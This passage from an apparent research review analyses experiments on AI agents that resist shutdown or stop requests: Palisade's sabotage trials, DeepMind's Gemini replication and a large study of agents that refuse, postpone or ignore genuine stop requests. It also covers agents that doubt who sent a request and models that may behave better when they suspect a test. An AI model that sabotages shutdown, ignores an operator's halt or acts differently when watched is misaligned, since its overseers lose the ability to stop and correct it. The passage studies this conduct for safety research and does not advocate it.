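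This is the best evidence that earlier work can keep a model on a course of action, but it is doubtful that the effort spent was the cause. Both histories contained ten steps, so the amount of work was the same, but the searches had different subjects. The dead-end searches followed people connected with the event. That may have looked like a promising lead, which even an agent that ignores sunk costs would follow. The agents may also have reused names from the record in their next searches, much as Gumaan's models repeated failed calls.

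Xiao and Yu also varied the number of dead-end steps, which is a more direct test of effort. Qwen3-Next switched far less often after only two steps, and the other models showed small declines or none as the number rose to ten. If accumulated effort were the main cause, two steps should matter much less than ten.

If models persisted to justify their own decisions, as Staw's explanation suggests, they should switch more readily when the failed work was someone else's. No model showed a detectable difference, and Qwen3-Next's estimate of −8 points was in the opposite direction. Along with o4-mini's greater tendency to abandon its own investment, this makes it look unlikely that responsibility for earlier decisions leads models to persist.

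The comparison may have been too weak to reveal such an effect, however. It presented the earlier work as a short list of steps at the top of the question, whereas the main test presented it as a series of tool calls. For three models the difference was exactly zero, as we would expect if they switched nearly every time under both descriptions. There would then have been little persistence for responsibility to explain. A null result here is also not evidence against the idea that the record itself makes a model more likely to continue, since the same text would have that effect whoever had done the work.

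In an exploratory version, the researchers manipulated the first five searches so that the agent's own work, rather than an invented history, led towards the dead end. Many agents answered before making an unmanipulated search. Among runs that included one, the agent switched in 85% for Opus 5 and 96% for Qwen3-Next, although only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs got that far. The agents that kept searching may have been the ones most inclined to change course, so these rates are probably too high for agents in general. Still, they give little reason to think that doing the work themselves made the agents less willing to switch.

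### Nets that are nearly full

Some models persisted more strongly in the fishing game that *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* used to test goal switching. In each of 300 rounds, the player chose crab, octopus or fish, and the game added the quantity offered for that animal to a net. A full net earned a point. The net could hold only one kind of animal, so switching emptied it. The quantities offered changed gradually and sometimes suddenly, which often made it worth giving up a partly filled net.

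Suppose a net that can hold 33 units has 28 units of crab in it, and the next offers are 5 of crab or 8 of fish. Choosing crab fills the net immediately, while switching to fish would take five rounds to fill it at that rate. Keeping the crab is sensible because it still counts towards a point, so it is not strictly a sunk cost.

The researchers allowed for this by calculating when a perfect player would switch and scoring how far each player persisted beyond that point. GPT-5's score of 4.55 shows it persisted too long, and it filled about two fewer nets than people did. But each unit added to a net raises the amount collected and lowers the amount still needed, as each step does in a 40-step task. GPT-5 may have overvalued what it had already collected, or it may have been too eager to fill a net that was nearly full. Comparing nets of different sizes would help separate these explanations.

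### Changing plans and obeying orders

These experiments measured investment decisions, advice or willingness to change strategy, and the models were always free to choose. Nobody told them to stop, even when Qwen3-Next kept searching along a dead end. An operator's instruction to stop takes away that freedom, and a model that sticks with a bad plan might still obey it at once.

A willingness to change plans also doesn't show that an agent will be easy to stop. In Xiao and Yu's test, an agent that switched was still trying to answer the same question, but in a better way. An agent determined to finish should abandon failing methods quickly, because they delay the result. An agent that tries ten ways to fix a bug and readily drops each one shows no attachment to its past work, but it may still ignore a request to stop before it tries an eleventh.

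## The case that unclear instructions explain the resistance

An agent told to finish a task and then told to stop cannot obey both instructions. If nobody has said which takes priority, it has to guess, and it may wrongly guess that finishing the task does. It would then keep working because it had misunderstood its operator, regardless of how close it was to finishing.

This view comes mainly from an argument about experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. In 2025, Palisade gave models a series of math problems and, partway through, told them asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could finish. According to Perez, the study grew to more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when their instructions told them to allow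 it.

The resistance could be a sign of something like a survival drive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested the more mundane explanation that the models did not know whether shutting down or finishing the math problems took priority.

### A shutdown notice at the third problem

The team rebuilt the experiment from transcripts that Palisade had released. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to keep running a command that gave it the next problem until it received the message "Done". It then had to submit all its answers. The third time it ran the command, it received a problem and a notice that running the command again would shut it down. If it allowed the shutdown, it could not submit any answers.

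The researchers ran five versions, with 1,000 episodes of each.

| What the model knew beforehand | When the shutdown came | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | Third problem | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | Third problem | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | Third problem | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | Third problem | 100% |
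| Nothing about a shutdown | After it submitted its answers | 100% |

They also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from the same year, with 500 episodes each. Neither model tried to avoid the shutdown.

Google DeepMind concluded that the conflict between instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted hardest when it expected to be wiped. It should also have resisted after submitting its answers, since a shutdown ends its run then too.

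The researchers did not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they allowed for a mild preference for survival. Their perfect scores also don't rule out rare failures. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. For comparison, the lowest average rate that Biyani and colleagues found was 0.8%.

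### What counted as resisting

Under the strict scoring rule, Gemini counted as complying only if its next action was to run the shutdown command. If it looked around the file system before running the command, the researchers counted that as non-compliance. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its rates can't be compared with these.

The 7% figure greatly overstates Gemini's resistance, because in that version nobody had told it to allow the shutdown. It had been told to submit its answers and warned that its next request would end the run. In many episodes it tried to submit early or save its results, which broke no instruction. A user might well have preferred that to losing the answers.

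The 16% non-compliance in the second version is more worrying because the user had said in advance that the model must comply. But that figure includes everything from listing files to trying to interfere with the shutdown, and the write-up does not give a breakdown.

The rule could also count compliance as resistance. The researchers noticed that Gemini sometimes made no tool call because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. In an ordinary harness this would have worked, since an agent stops by producing an output without a tool call. The researchers therefore changed the instructions to say both that shutdown took precedence and that the model should keep requesting problems. Because they made both changes at once, the rise from 84% to 100% combines their effects. Part of it may come from runs in which Gemini was already trying to comply but did so in the wrong way.

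Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The researchers had another copy of Gemini classify the reasoning written right after the notice, and checked a sample by hand. This possibility came up in 33% of non-compliant episodes in the first version and 89% in the second. That leaves only about 18 of 1,000 episodes in which Gemini was told to comply, did not, and never raised it. But the researchers did not report how often Gemini raised it and complied anyway, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the resistance.

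### When clearer wording did not help

Palisade ran a follow-up with clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. Palisade's wording also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when DeepMind tried both in its own version of the experiment. DeepMind's researchers took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive, perhaps too sensitive, to how people instruct them.

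Perez reports that most models became more likely to resist when Palisade moved the order to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt. This fits poorly with the explanation that unclear instructions cause the resistance. A system prompt is a standing instruction that outranks anything the user types, so the order should be clearest there. A supporter of the explanation could reply that the task was in the user's message, which came later and may have seemed more pressing. That may be right, but the resistance would then come from the order being less prominent than the task, and an order can be clear without being prominent.

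The wording of the stop request also matters. Biyani and colleagues sent several versions without a signature system, all of which told the agent to stop or made clear that nobody needed its work. On a set of bug-fixing tasks, non-compliance was 0.9% when the request said that a human overseer wanted an emergency halt, and 20.6% when it said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. Both ordered the agent to terminate immediately, but the budget version also gave a reason that sounds like a deadline. In one case, Kimi K3 responded to it by hurrying to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

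That misreading is easy to confuse with an effect of being close to finishing. A warning about a budget gives an agent a reason to hurry, and hurrying makes more sense if the job is nearly done. A stop request may also be less clear when little work is left. If an agent has just begun to rewrite a program, "stop" probably means that it should stop immediately. If it has written the whole program and needs only to save the file, it might reasonably think that the operator would want the file saved. Resistance could then rise near the end because the request had become more ambiguous. In that case, an instruction that explicitly covered this situation should remove the rise. If agents instead had a real pull towards finishing, the instruction would have to outweigh it.

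### Unfinished work at a fixed point

Google DeepMind always sent the notice at the third problem, except in the version where it came after submission. The experiment therefore can't show whether Gemini would have resisted more at the last problem than at the first. Gemini also had no obvious way to tell how many problems remained, because it was told to continue until it saw "Done". But it could quickly finish a smaller version of the task by submitting the answers it already had, and it often tried to.

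Gemini could also still have had a pull towards finishing even though it complied perfectly under clear instructions. In the earlier formula, an agent ignores a stop request when continuing is worth more to it than S, the value it places on obeying. Telling an agent that shutdown comes before everything else should raise S. With the same invented numbers as before, continuing is worth 8.8 with two steps left. An agent with an S of 5 resists at that point, but if the instruction raises S to 12, it stops whenever the request arrives. Continuing is still worth more to it near the end, but its behavior doesn't reveal this.

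The version in which Gemini complied 84% of the time would be a better test, because compliance there could rise or fall. If unclear instructions fully explained the resistance, moving the notice to a later problem should leave the rate about the same, unless the move changed how the model interprets the notice.

The version with the shutdown after submission is good evidence against a survival drive, but it does not help to choose between the other explanations, because it removes both the conflict between instructions and the unfinished work. Once the answers are in, the agent has achieved its goal whether or not it stops, so a drive to finish the task would give it no reason to resist. Stopping would not waste its earlier effort either, so an agent with a sunk-cost bias should also comply.

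When Gemini was told to comply and did not, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. This does not establish a sunk-cost effect, because the progress consisted of answers that would still count if Gemini managed to submit them. Saving them offered a future benefit, much like keeping a partly filled net in the fishing game. Testing for a sunk-cost effect would have required making the earlier answers worthless and seeing whether Gemini still tried to protect them.

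### Instruction following or instrumental reasoning

In the comments on the post, one critic argued that Google DeepMind had missed what makes the behavior interesting. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should all find reasons to avoid shutdown, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The critic thought Gemini recognized that avoiding shutdown would help it, but gave this less weight than an explicit order. A clear instruction can fix one unwanted behavior at a time, but nobody can list every such behavior in a prompt. The critic also expected this kind of reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

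One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow form, a model has a task and infers that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing. In the general form, training has made the model tend to preserve itself whatever its task, although instructions may override this. The researcher thought that instruction following and the narrow form were enough to explain the results. The general form might also exist, but this experiment was not evidence for it.

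The critic did not accept that the distinction mattered, because a model that concludes in every session that it should avoid shutdown will behave much like one with a permanent drive to do so. The researcher thought the distinction was crucial, because if a model gets its goals from its instructions, its operators can also give it limits that override those goals, which makes the worst outcomes much easier to avoid.

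Another commenter doubted that the instructions in the second version were ambiguous. If you were asked to take a math quiz and told to let anyone who came for your pen take it, the commenter argued, you would hardly hide the pen. One of the researchers answered that an escape room is a better comparison. If a voice there announces that taking the next key will end the game early, a player may well assume that getting around this is part of the game. This fits Gemini's written reasoning, but it is not very reassuring, because agents doing real work will also meet strange and sudden messages.

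Clearer instructions are a limited remedy. A commenter predicted that a general statement, such as that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent, would not have stopped the resistance. The researcher agreed, because the user's intent is unclear in such an odd situation. Operators therefore have to foresee the conflict and settle it in advance, but most people who give an agent a task don't say what should happen if they change their minds.

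Both sides of this dispute accept that Gemini resisted because a shutdown would have kept it from finishing, which is also where the near-completion view starts. Unclear instructions explain why the model had a choice to make, but not why it ever chose the task. If it had merely been unsure which instruction took priority, it could have chosen the shutdown every time. In the second version it usually did choose the shutdown, so its tendency to choose the task was fairly weak. The commenters argued about what kind of reasoning produced that tendency, but nobody asked whether it would have been stronger at a later problem.

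### Carrying on by default

An agent follows nearly every step with another tool call, and it may keep doing so unless something makes it stop. It may therefore continue even without a specific tendency to finish tasks.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents stop using a source they consider useless. They gave seven agents questions to answer by searching a collection of Wikipedia articles, with up to eight actions for each question. In one version, every search returned unrelated paragraphs. After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether it had been useful. They did this in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question could not affect what the agent did next in the original.

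Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments of the failing source, the agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But they rarely then answered from memory. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 1 of 292 questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. The researchers had written down their main predictions in advance, and the pattern held on 300 new questions.

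When Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B answer once it had judged five results useless, it was right 14.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they let it continue.

The next table gives the chance that an agent answered at a given step instead of searching again, by the number of failed results it had just seen in a row. It pools several versions of the test, including some in which the source failed only temporarily.

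| Agent | After 1–2 failures | After 4–5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 23% |

Most of these agents almost never gave up after one or two failures, when they had hardly invested any effort. The source kept returning unrelated text, which didn't suggest that the task was nearly finished. So an agent can be very persistent without a sunk-cost or near-completion effect. Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable model in the test, became more willing to stop as failures piled up, which is the opposite of a sunk-cost effect.

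Qwen2.5-7B was much less likely to stop after four or five failures, which makes it look like an exception. But by then it had already answered many of the questions on which it gives up easily, so the later figure comes mostly from questions on which it tends to persist. The agents that almost never stopped could also have a sunk-cost effect that the data can't show, because a stopping rate that starts near zero can hardly fall.

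Some of the persistence came from the instructions. The basic prompt told agents to answer by using the articles and did not mention answering from memory. When the prompt explicitly allowed this, Qwen3-8B's success with the failing source rose from 0.7% to 20%, though it also began to give up early when the source was about to recover. But unclear instructions were not the only cause. Another version of the prompt told agents to stop searching after five useless results in a row and answer from memory, and agents followed even this clear rule only partly, if at all.

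Stating an action limit mostly affected when the agents stopped. The three smallest models typically answered at the eighth action when the stated limit was 8, and at the sixteenth when it was 16.

Agents did better when the harness forced them to answer after they had judged five results useless. With the failing source, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 0% to 38%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 40% to 51%. The models could already tell that the source was useless, but they did not act on that judgment by stopping.

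Other research on search agents supports the same conclusion. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) found that agents able to see their full history often kept choosing links they had already recognized as irrelevant.

If an agent carries on simply by default, it should be about as hard to stop early in a task as late. If it carries on because it copies its earlier tool calls, resistance should grow with the work done, as it would with a sunk-cost effect. The near-zero rates in the table fit a constant default, but they come mainly from small models and runs of at most eight actions. Agents that work for hundreds of steps may behave differently.

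Nobody in these tests asked the agents to stop searching midway. Ignoring their own judgment that a source is useless differs from ignoring an order, and a stop request is a new message that might break the pattern. Still, a tendency to keep doing the same thing would explain why so many agents carry on without comment. On the bug-fixing tasks, about half of the non-compliant responses that Biyani and colleagues collected with the signature system in place gave no reason for continuing. This tendency does not explain agents that refuse because they doubt who sent the request. It explains even less well why Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then asked to postpone it, since the model had to interrupt its routine to ask.

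## Does refusal to stop rise towards the end of a task?

Both a near-completion effect and a sunk-cost effect should make agents ignore stop requests more often towards the end of a task. A rise would fit either explanation, but a flat or falling rate would count against both. In Google DeepMind's experiment, resistance disappeared once the instructions gave shutdown priority, but the experiment can't show whether resistance rises towards the end because the shutdown notice came at a fixed point in the task.

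Across 63,000 tests, Biyani and colleagues varied how far into a task the agent was told to stop. Non-compliance rose as the instruction came later in one set of tasks, fell towards the end in another and stayed level in a third.

### Cutting recordings at ten points

The researchers drew 50 tasks from each of three sources. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix bugs in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2, it does varied jobs from a command line. SWE-chat contains recordings of real developers working with a coding agent.

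On the two benchmarks, the researchers first recorded each model's own attempt at the task. In SWE-chat, they gave every model the same developer's session. They cut each recording at ten randomly chosen points and tested seven models with six differently worded requests. The software blocked any command the model then issued, so the tests show only what a model tried to do immediately afterwards.

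Every stop request in the main tests was genuine, and the model could check the request's signature before deciding. Postponing, refusing or trying to continue the task counted as non-compliance. The researchers separately counted replies that neither stopped nor did any of these things, such as empty or badly formatted ones. These made up 2% to 6% of replies in each dataset, but 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's replies on Terminal-Bench, more than twice its non-compliance rate there. A change in non-compliance therefore may not mean an equal change in how often the model stops.

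The smaller batch of runs without a signature check counted every reply without a decision as non-compliant. The runs with the check used a less strict rule, so comparing the two rates exaggerates the difference the check made. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance was 3.6% with the check and 17.3% without it. But 9.7% of replies with the check failed to stop, for whatever reason, so the rate without the check was less than twice as high when both are counted the same way.

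### A rise, a fall and a flat line

The table compares non-compliance in the first and last parts of the recordings. For the benchmarks, each part is a tenth of the recording. In SWE-chat, the requests came between 10% and 90% of the way through, and each part is a fifth of that range. Only the three models that resisted most have their own rows.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
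|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6% → 6.1% | 1.0% → 8.7% | 1.1% → 3.0% | 6.5% → 20.0% | 3.2% → 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 21.6% → 2.9% | 6.3% → 4.4% | 9.7% → 6.7% | 35.5% → 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% → 1.4% | 4.4% → 1.0% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 0.0% → 16.7% | 19.4% → 30.0% |
| All seven models | 0.3% → 1.2% | 4.0% → 1.9% | 1.2% → 1.5% | 2.3% → 10.0% | 14.8% → 22.9% |

The SWE-bench results come closest to what both explanations predict, but the numbers are small. The rise from 0.3% to 1.2% is a rise from 7 non-compliant responses in the first tenth to 25 in the last, each out of about 2,100. DeepSeek produced 13 of the 18 extra responses. The rate had also already reached 1.2% just before the halfway point, then dropped and climbed back.

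DeepSeek's overall resistance rate on SWE-bench was 3.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 6.2%. If its 3,000 responses were independent, the interval would be less than a third as wide. Much of the resistance probably came from a few tasks, and something peculiar to those tasks could explain the rise.

On Terminal-Bench, the pooled refusal rate started at 4.0%, peaked at 4.5% just after the middle of the task and ended at 1.9%. In SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout. The SWE-chat result is weaker evidence against a late rise than it seems, because no request to stop came in the last tenth of a session, when being close to finishing should matter most.

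DeepSeek was harder to stop late in a task than early in all five columns, which the averages don't show. This is the study's best evidence that resistance can grow as a task goes on. On Terminal-Bench, however, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.0% in the first tenth of the task to 10.6% in the fourth, then stayed between 8.7% and 12.0% until the end. This timing is odd, because being close to finishing should have had its largest effect later, and a reluctance to waste past effort should have kept growing.

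DeepSeek may have behaved differently at the start because it had only just read the instructions on handling a shutdown. It may also have become more likely to keep issuing commands once it had issued several, much as the small models copied their own failed tool calls. Either effect would produce an early rise followed by a plateau.

Without the signature check, the pooled rate rose on both benchmarks. But each model had only about 30 responses in each tenth, so DeepSeek's 20.0% is 6 responses out of 30. On Terminal-Bench, the pooled rate fell to 14.3% in the ninth tenth and then rose to 22.9% in the last, so much of the apparent rise depends on which tenths are compared.

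DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi produced about 94% of the non-compliant responses in the main tests. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 almost always complied, so there was little room for their non-compliance rates to vary with position in the task. Other models from the same companies may comply less often. In a separate SWE-bench test that used only the plain stop request, without the signature check, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of 50 runs, while Claude Opus 5 always stopped.

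### Doubts about who sent the request

Qwen's rate of refusing to stop on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of a task to 2.9% in the last. The reasons models gave suggest that this happened because they often thought the request was fake early in a task and rarely did later, rather than because they were close to finishing.

Across all seven models, responses that called the request suspicious fell from 2.8% of the total in the first tenth to 0.3% in the last, or from about 60 responses to 6. The pooled rate of non-compliance fell by less than that, so it would not have fallen without the drop in suspicion. Biyani and colleagues don't break down suspicious responses by model and position together, but Qwen must account for most of the drop. The other six models gave only about 20 non-compliant responses in the first tenth, so at least 40 of the 60 suspicious ones came from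 Qwen. Qwen's non-compliant responses then fell by 56, close to the fall of 54 in suspicious responses across all models.

It is unclear why the suspicion faded. More frequent checking doesn't explain it, because the share of responses in which models checked signatures fell from 53% in the first tenth of the task to 36% in the last.

On Terminal-Bench, Qwen complied more often when it had verified the request, failing to comply in 1.8% of those cases and 28.7% of the others. This doesn't prove that checking made it comply, since a model already inclined to dismiss a message may not check it. Suspicion also depended on the reason given for the request. When the reason was that production systems were down and the operator needed the agent's resources, 71% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench called the request suspicious.

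Agents should be suspicious of some shutdown requests. The researchers also hid requests in files and database results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15 and Qwen in none. Gemini's near-perfect compliance with genuine requests therefore partly reflects a readiness to stop whoever asks, and Qwen's poor compliance partly reflects a caution that an operator might want in other circumstances.

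Fading suspicion can hide a growing reluctance to stop. If we leave out the suspicious responses on Terminal-Bench, the non-compliance rate rises from 1.1% in the first tenth of the task to 3.5% just after the middle, then falls to 1.6%. This is not a steady rise towards the end, but it shows that Qwen's falling rate is poor evidence against a near-completion effect.

Without the signature check in its instructions, Qwen's non-compliance on the same benchmark rose from 35.5% (11 of 31 responses) early in the task to 60.0% (18 of 30) late in the task. With the check, the model became easier to stop as the same tasks progressed. The stop request in that version also ended with a line claiming that the operator had signed it, which the other version lacked. Perhaps that line aroused suspicion early in a task, but the researchers did not test this.

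### Agents that say they are nearly finished

Another model, Jev 1.13, sorted the non-compliant responses by stated reason. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The SWE-chat column leaves out about 13 responses that Jev's labels did not cover.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looked suspicious | 13 | 287 | 57 |
| The task came first | 20 | 164 | 71 |
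| The work was nearly finished | 24 | 40 | 22 |
| Agreed to stop, but chose to postpone | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| No reason | 87 | 178 | 25 |
| Other | 20 | 75 | 49 |
| Total | 167 | 744 | 275 |

Models said they were nearly finished in 14.4% of the labeled responses on SWE-bench, 5.4% on Terminal-Bench and 8.0% in SWE-chat, a total of 86 responses in more than 62,000 tests. If being nearly finished often causes agents to resist stopping, they seldom mention it.

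On SWE-bench, 18 of the 24 came in the last 30% of the recordings. In SWE-chat, the number rose from 1 in the first fifth to 8 in the last, even though total non-compliance barely changed. But on Terminal-Bench, 15 of the 40 came just after the middle, and only 3 in the last 30%.

Tasks on the two benchmarks end differently, which may explain the contrast. On SWE-bench, an agent that has fixed the bug still has to submit the fix, and trying to submit it after a stop request counts as non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, an agent can declare the task complete by filling in a field, without issuing a command, and doing only that after a stop request doesn't count as non-compliance. A tendency to finish the task could therefore raise measured non-compliance on SWE-bench but not on Terminal-Bench.

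These stated reasons are not evidence of what caused the resistance. An agent that resists for some other reason can plausibly say it is nearly finished only near the end of a task, so this excuse should become more common later in the task even if nearness has no effect on whether the agent stops.

The labels could also miss cases in which a model kept going because the task was nearly finished. Between the first and last tenths of SWE-bench, the number of responses that gave no reason rose from 1 to 16, while the number in which the model said the work was nearly finished rose from 0 to 5. Most of the rise therefore came from models that carried on without giving a reason. Some may have wanted to finish and others may have been repeating an established pattern, and the labels can't separate the two.

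Jev could assign only one reason to each response, and it assigned "no reason" whenever that option scored at least 0.5, even if another reason scored higher. In an early test, its labels agreed with those of a simple text-matching program 98.9% of the time. This suggests that Jev labelled the responses consistently, but it isn't evidence that the responses revealed why the models acted as they did.

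Of the 86 cases in which agents said they were nearly finished, 66 were replies to the automatic shutdown signal or the token-budget warning, and only two were replies to the emergency halt from a human overseer. Neither of the first two messages mentions a person who wants the agent to stop or any harm from a short delay, so an agent could easily conclude that it had time to finish. Agents that were equally close to finishing were apparently more willing to use this as an excuse after a routine notice than in an emergency.

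### Telling the agent its work won't be used

One of the six requests included the explanation that the team that had asked for the work had cancelled it and that the agent's changes "will not be merged" into the project. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether agents resist stopping for the sake of the result.

The near-completion view predicts that this news makes an agent easier to stop. In the earlier example, an agent two steps from the end stopped once the result had lost most of its value, because continuing was worth 3.4 and obeying was worth 5. If the same agent has a sunk-cost bias with λ = 1 and has already done 38 steps, past effort adds 3.8 to the value of continuing. The total is then 7.2, which is more than 5, so the agent still resists. A cancelled task should therefore reduce resistance sharply if agents consider only the future, and less if they also count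 past effort.

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Plain stop | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% |
| Overseer's emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Production outage | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 18.3% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 6.3% | 22.5% |
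| Token budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 31.1% |

With the signature check, cancellation led to the least non-compliance in all three datasets. That favors the forward-looking view, but the difference from the next-lowest request was small. On SWE-bench, for example, cancellation led to 16 non-compliant responses, compared with 20 for the plain stop. Without the check, the overseer's halt led to less non-compliance than cancellation on both benchmarks, although it included no information about whether anyone would use the work.

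Cancelling a task reduces the value of the result, but it also withdraws the original instruction, and the cancellation comes from the team that gave that instruction. An agent unsure whether to finish or stop no longer has to choose between two instructions. The view that unclear instructions cause the resistance therefore also predicts that cancellation should work well.

If agents resist near the end because they value the result, cancellation should also flatten any rise in non-compliance over the course of a task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from zero in the first tenth of the task to 0.8% in the last tenth with the cancellation, compared with a rise from 0.2% to 2.7% with the scheduled shutdown. This difference is consistent with that explanation. But non-compliance with the plain stop rose even less, from zero to 0.5%, although the plain stop gave the agent no reason to think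 its work had lost its value. A couple of responses either way would change all of these figures.

A cleaner comparison would use two cancellation messages that are identical except that one says the team will still use the finished part. Any difference in refusals would then be much easier to attribute to the value of the work.

### Other things that change along a recording

An agent's position in the recording is a poor measure of its progress through the task. The researchers measured position by counting the agent's messages on SWE-bench and in SWE-chat, but by counting the outputs it had received on Terminal-Bench. On the benchmarks, each model also has its own recording, so the same relative position falls at different stages of the work for different models. Halfway through, one model may be looking for the bug while another is checking its fix.

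The way the stop request was delivered could also have affected the results. On SWE-bench, the request replaced the output of the agent's last command. An agent that had just run a test would not have seen the result, and might have run the test again to find out whether its fix had worked, which would count as non-compliance. This would probably happen more often late in a task, when agents do more testing, even if they had no stronger tendency to finish. On Terminal-Bench, the request came after the output, so the agent could read both.

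In SWE-chat, the model under test often saw thousands of words of work by a different model. Because it hadn't done that work itself, the dataset is a doubtful test of sunk cost. The model might still treat the history as its own, since it reads all its past work as text anyway. In the earlier tests with dead-end searches, telling models that another assistant had done the work made no detectable difference. The concern is therefore less serious than it would be with people, but it still applies.

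Late requests in SWE-chat also looked less like tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their average estimate was 0.85 for early requests and 0.74 for late ones. In sessions with both, the late transcripts scored 0.11 lower. On the two benchmarks, the scores stayed above 0.94 throughout.

If models behave better when they think they are being tested, they should comply less with requests to stop as SWE-chat sessions go on and begin to look more real. Refusals could then rise late in a session even if the amount of work done or left had no effect. The pooled refusal rate stayed almost flat, but DeepSeek and Kimi both became harder to stop in the last part of the sessions, and weaker suspicion of a test could have contributed.

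*Shutdown evaluations for AI agents*, a funding request on Manifund by two of the study's co-authors, argues that models that recognize a test can only look more compliant than they are. Any resistance seen in tests would then be a lower bound on resistance in real use. This is plausible for many tests but too strong as a general rule. When Gemini resisted shutdown in 2025, it often considered in its reasoning that the notice might be part of the challenge, so suspecting a test may have made it more likely to resist.

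The estimates also came from outside judges who saw the full exchange, including the model's reply, so they describe how the transcripts looked to the judges and don't show what the tested models believed. The judges may have found the late transcripts more realistic simply because they were longer and contained more ordinary work.

### Stopping before a task and during it

Munirathinam's health-check experiment also varied the timing, but only between the first and second command. Since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped, the experiment could not have shown a difference between the two timings.

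The task was also very short. After the halt, the models ran about 2.5 more commands on average before writing their summaries. Even models halted after one command were already close to the end, compared with agents that work for hundreds of steps. They might have continued because of a strong pull towards finishing, but there was no longer version of the task to show how they would behave with much more left to do.

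Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in most of its runs but not all, so how often it stopped could have varied with the timing of the halt. But the halt always came after the second command, so there are no earlier or later halts to compare.

Munirathinam also makes a broader comparison with another experiment in the same paper, in which agents learned at login that the server did not allow automated access. The paper argues that an agent loses little by withdrawing at that point because it "has not yet invested in a task", whereas an agent in the middle of a task is already committed to completing it. If this is right, every model should be easier to turn away at login than to stop partway through a task.

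| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped during the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The two OpenAI models' results fit the argument, but Gemini's go the other way, so the contrast is not a general rule. With 20 runs in each group, Gemini's difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that starting work made Gemini more obedient.

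Even for the OpenAI models, having begun the task is only one of several possible explanations. The login notice said that the machine was a production system and that its owner prohibited automated access, while the later message said only that someone had halted the operation. An agent might respect a ban on entering a sensitive system more than an unexplained interruption to a harmless check. The tasks also differed, because the agent needed only to find out how much disk space was free at login, while the halt interrupted a check with several parts.

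The agents also received the login notice as soon as they connected, while the halt often arrived at the end of a command's output, where the OpenAI models overlooked it. Overlooking the halt can't be the whole explanation, because these models carried on even when it appeared in the conversation and they noticed it. They may have continued because of the effort they had already made, because the end was close, or because they believed the original instruction still took priority.

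A fair comparison would use the same message, sent through the same channel, before the first command and after several. It would also need a model that sometimes obeys and sometimes doesn't.

### Changed instructions and interrupted reasoning

Studies of other kinds of interruption vary the timing more. *When Users Change Their Mind* gave web-browsing agents changed instructions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the length of an uninterrupted run, and measured whether they completed the revised task. Nobody asked the agents to stop, so a low score could reflect confusion or lack of skill as easily as unwillingness to abandon the old plan.

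The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 47% of tasks when the change came 20% of the way through a run and 57% when it came 80% of the way through. If it had become more attached to its original plan as it worked, it might have done worse with late changes. But late in a run, it had also learned more about the website, which could have made the revised task easier.

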